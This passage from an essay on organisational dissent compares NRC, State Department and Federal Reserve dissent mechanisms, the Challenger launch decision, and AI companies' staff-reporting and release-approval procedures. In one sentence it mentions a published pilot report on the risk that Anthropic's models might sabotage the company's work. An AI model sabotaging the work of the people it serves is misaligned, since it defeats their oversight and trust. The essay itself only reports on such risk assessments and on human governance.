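It is hard to know how often these opinions change the agency's position, but there is better evidence of how filing them affects staff. In 2018 the nuclear engineer David Lochbaum obtained an internal study of reprisals against staff who raise concerns. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018), he took it as evidence that staff were afraid to speak. He worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, but the study's author had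 managed the agency's dissent programmes for years. Utility Dive reports that the study used surveys of employees who had gone through the process. Some had presumably lost their cases and may have been inclined to see unfairness, but people who have objected are also the ones managers are most likely to punish.

The NRC has tried to fix the programme by reviewing its procedures, collecting complaints from staff and drafting changes to deal with the most common ones. The problem evidently remained in June 2025, when former commissioners, senior managers and staff met to discuss the agency's culture. Part of one of their four sessions was about improving how the agency handles differing opinions, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025).

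The State Department's Dissent Channel guarantees a reply but rarely seems to change policy. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to call for American military strikes against the Syrian government. The memo leaked, and the policy stayed the same. In July 2021, about two dozen diplomats in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The secretary of state read the message and replied, but Kabul still fell in August amid a chaotic evacuation. Successes may be missing from this record, because the public usually hears only about messages that leak, and diplomats have more reason to leak a message if the department ignores it.

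Federal Reserve dissenters almost always lose the vote, but they can signal where policy may go next. In July 2025 two governors voted to cut interest rates while the majority held them steady, and the committee cut rates at its next meeting. The dissent doesn't fully explain the cut, because weak employment figures came out two days after the July vote. The dissenters may simply have read the economy correctly. Because the committee publishes its votes, outsiders can check later who was right.

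### What AI companies have written down

AI companies' published procedures mostly cover how staff can report a problem and who approves a release. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to have a reporting channel.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the company's responsible scaling officer. A report about that officer could go to the board. The officer and the chief executive decided together whether to release a model. The same year, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which included an anonymous hotline. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders may reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, and OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay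 a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

Microsoft's 2025 framework for frontier models leaves the final decision to executives and lets staff report concerns anonymously. Under Google DeepMind's framework, dangerous test results go to internal councils. At Meta, Wang approves releases, which the independent directors now review.

Thiokol had no one outside its management team who could say no. OpenAI's board committee and Meta's independent directors could fill that role, but only if objections reach them. NASA also had senior officials with the power to stop a launch, but they didn't know about the engineers' objections on the night before the Challenger launch. A simple remedy would be to send the board the safety team's original recommendation along with management's decision and the names of anyone who disagreed.

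The reporting channels work best for someone who has seen a broken rule or a specific danger. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was a professional judgement about the company's whole strategy. At the NRC, someone with a comparable judgement about an agency position could take it to a panel and get a written answer. The AI companies' frameworks do not promise researchers anything equivalent.

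Anthropic has come closest to publishing an internal second opinion. In October 2025 it released a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, along with a separate review by its alignment stress-testing team, which Hubinger led. Anthropic did this voluntarily, so a future management could decide not to repeat it.

Turner's proposal to Google went further by limiting delays to ten days and requiring a yearly report to staff on overruled advice. The time limit addresses the concern that formal dissent is too slow for a competitive industry. Disclosure is harder for a company to accept. If the company released a model over a recorded objection and the model then caused harm, the objection would be valuable evidence for anyone suing it. Managers might therefore discourage staff from putting objections in writing, and the record would understate the disagreement.

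### Objecting in private and in public

The students in these experiments and Thiokol's engineers argued in private, and NRC staff and diplomats usually start by writing to their superiors. This research therefore provides little evidence about scientists who criticise their employers on X, where customers, competitors and politicians can read the criticism.

Publicity may make managers less willing to listen. In January 2017 about 1,000 State Department employees signed a Dissent Channel memo against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries, and a draft reached the press. The White House press secretary said the signers should "either get with the program or they can go". After that, an official who privately found the memo persuasive would have had a hard time saying so.

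The Federal Reserve is the best example of an organisation where public dissent causes little trouble. Its dissenters, however, are full committee members whose job is to vote, and everyone expects some of them to be outvoted. An AI researcher who contradicts the chief executive usually has no vote, and the press treats the disagreement as news because it is rare.

Boisjoly did not go public that night. He told the Rogers Commission that he accepted management's right to decide after hearing its engineers, and saw no point in doing more than he already had. Calling a newspaper might not have stopped the launch the next morning. The launch director probably would have stopped it if Boisjoly had called him, assuming the director's testimony is right, but Boisjoly had no established way to do that.
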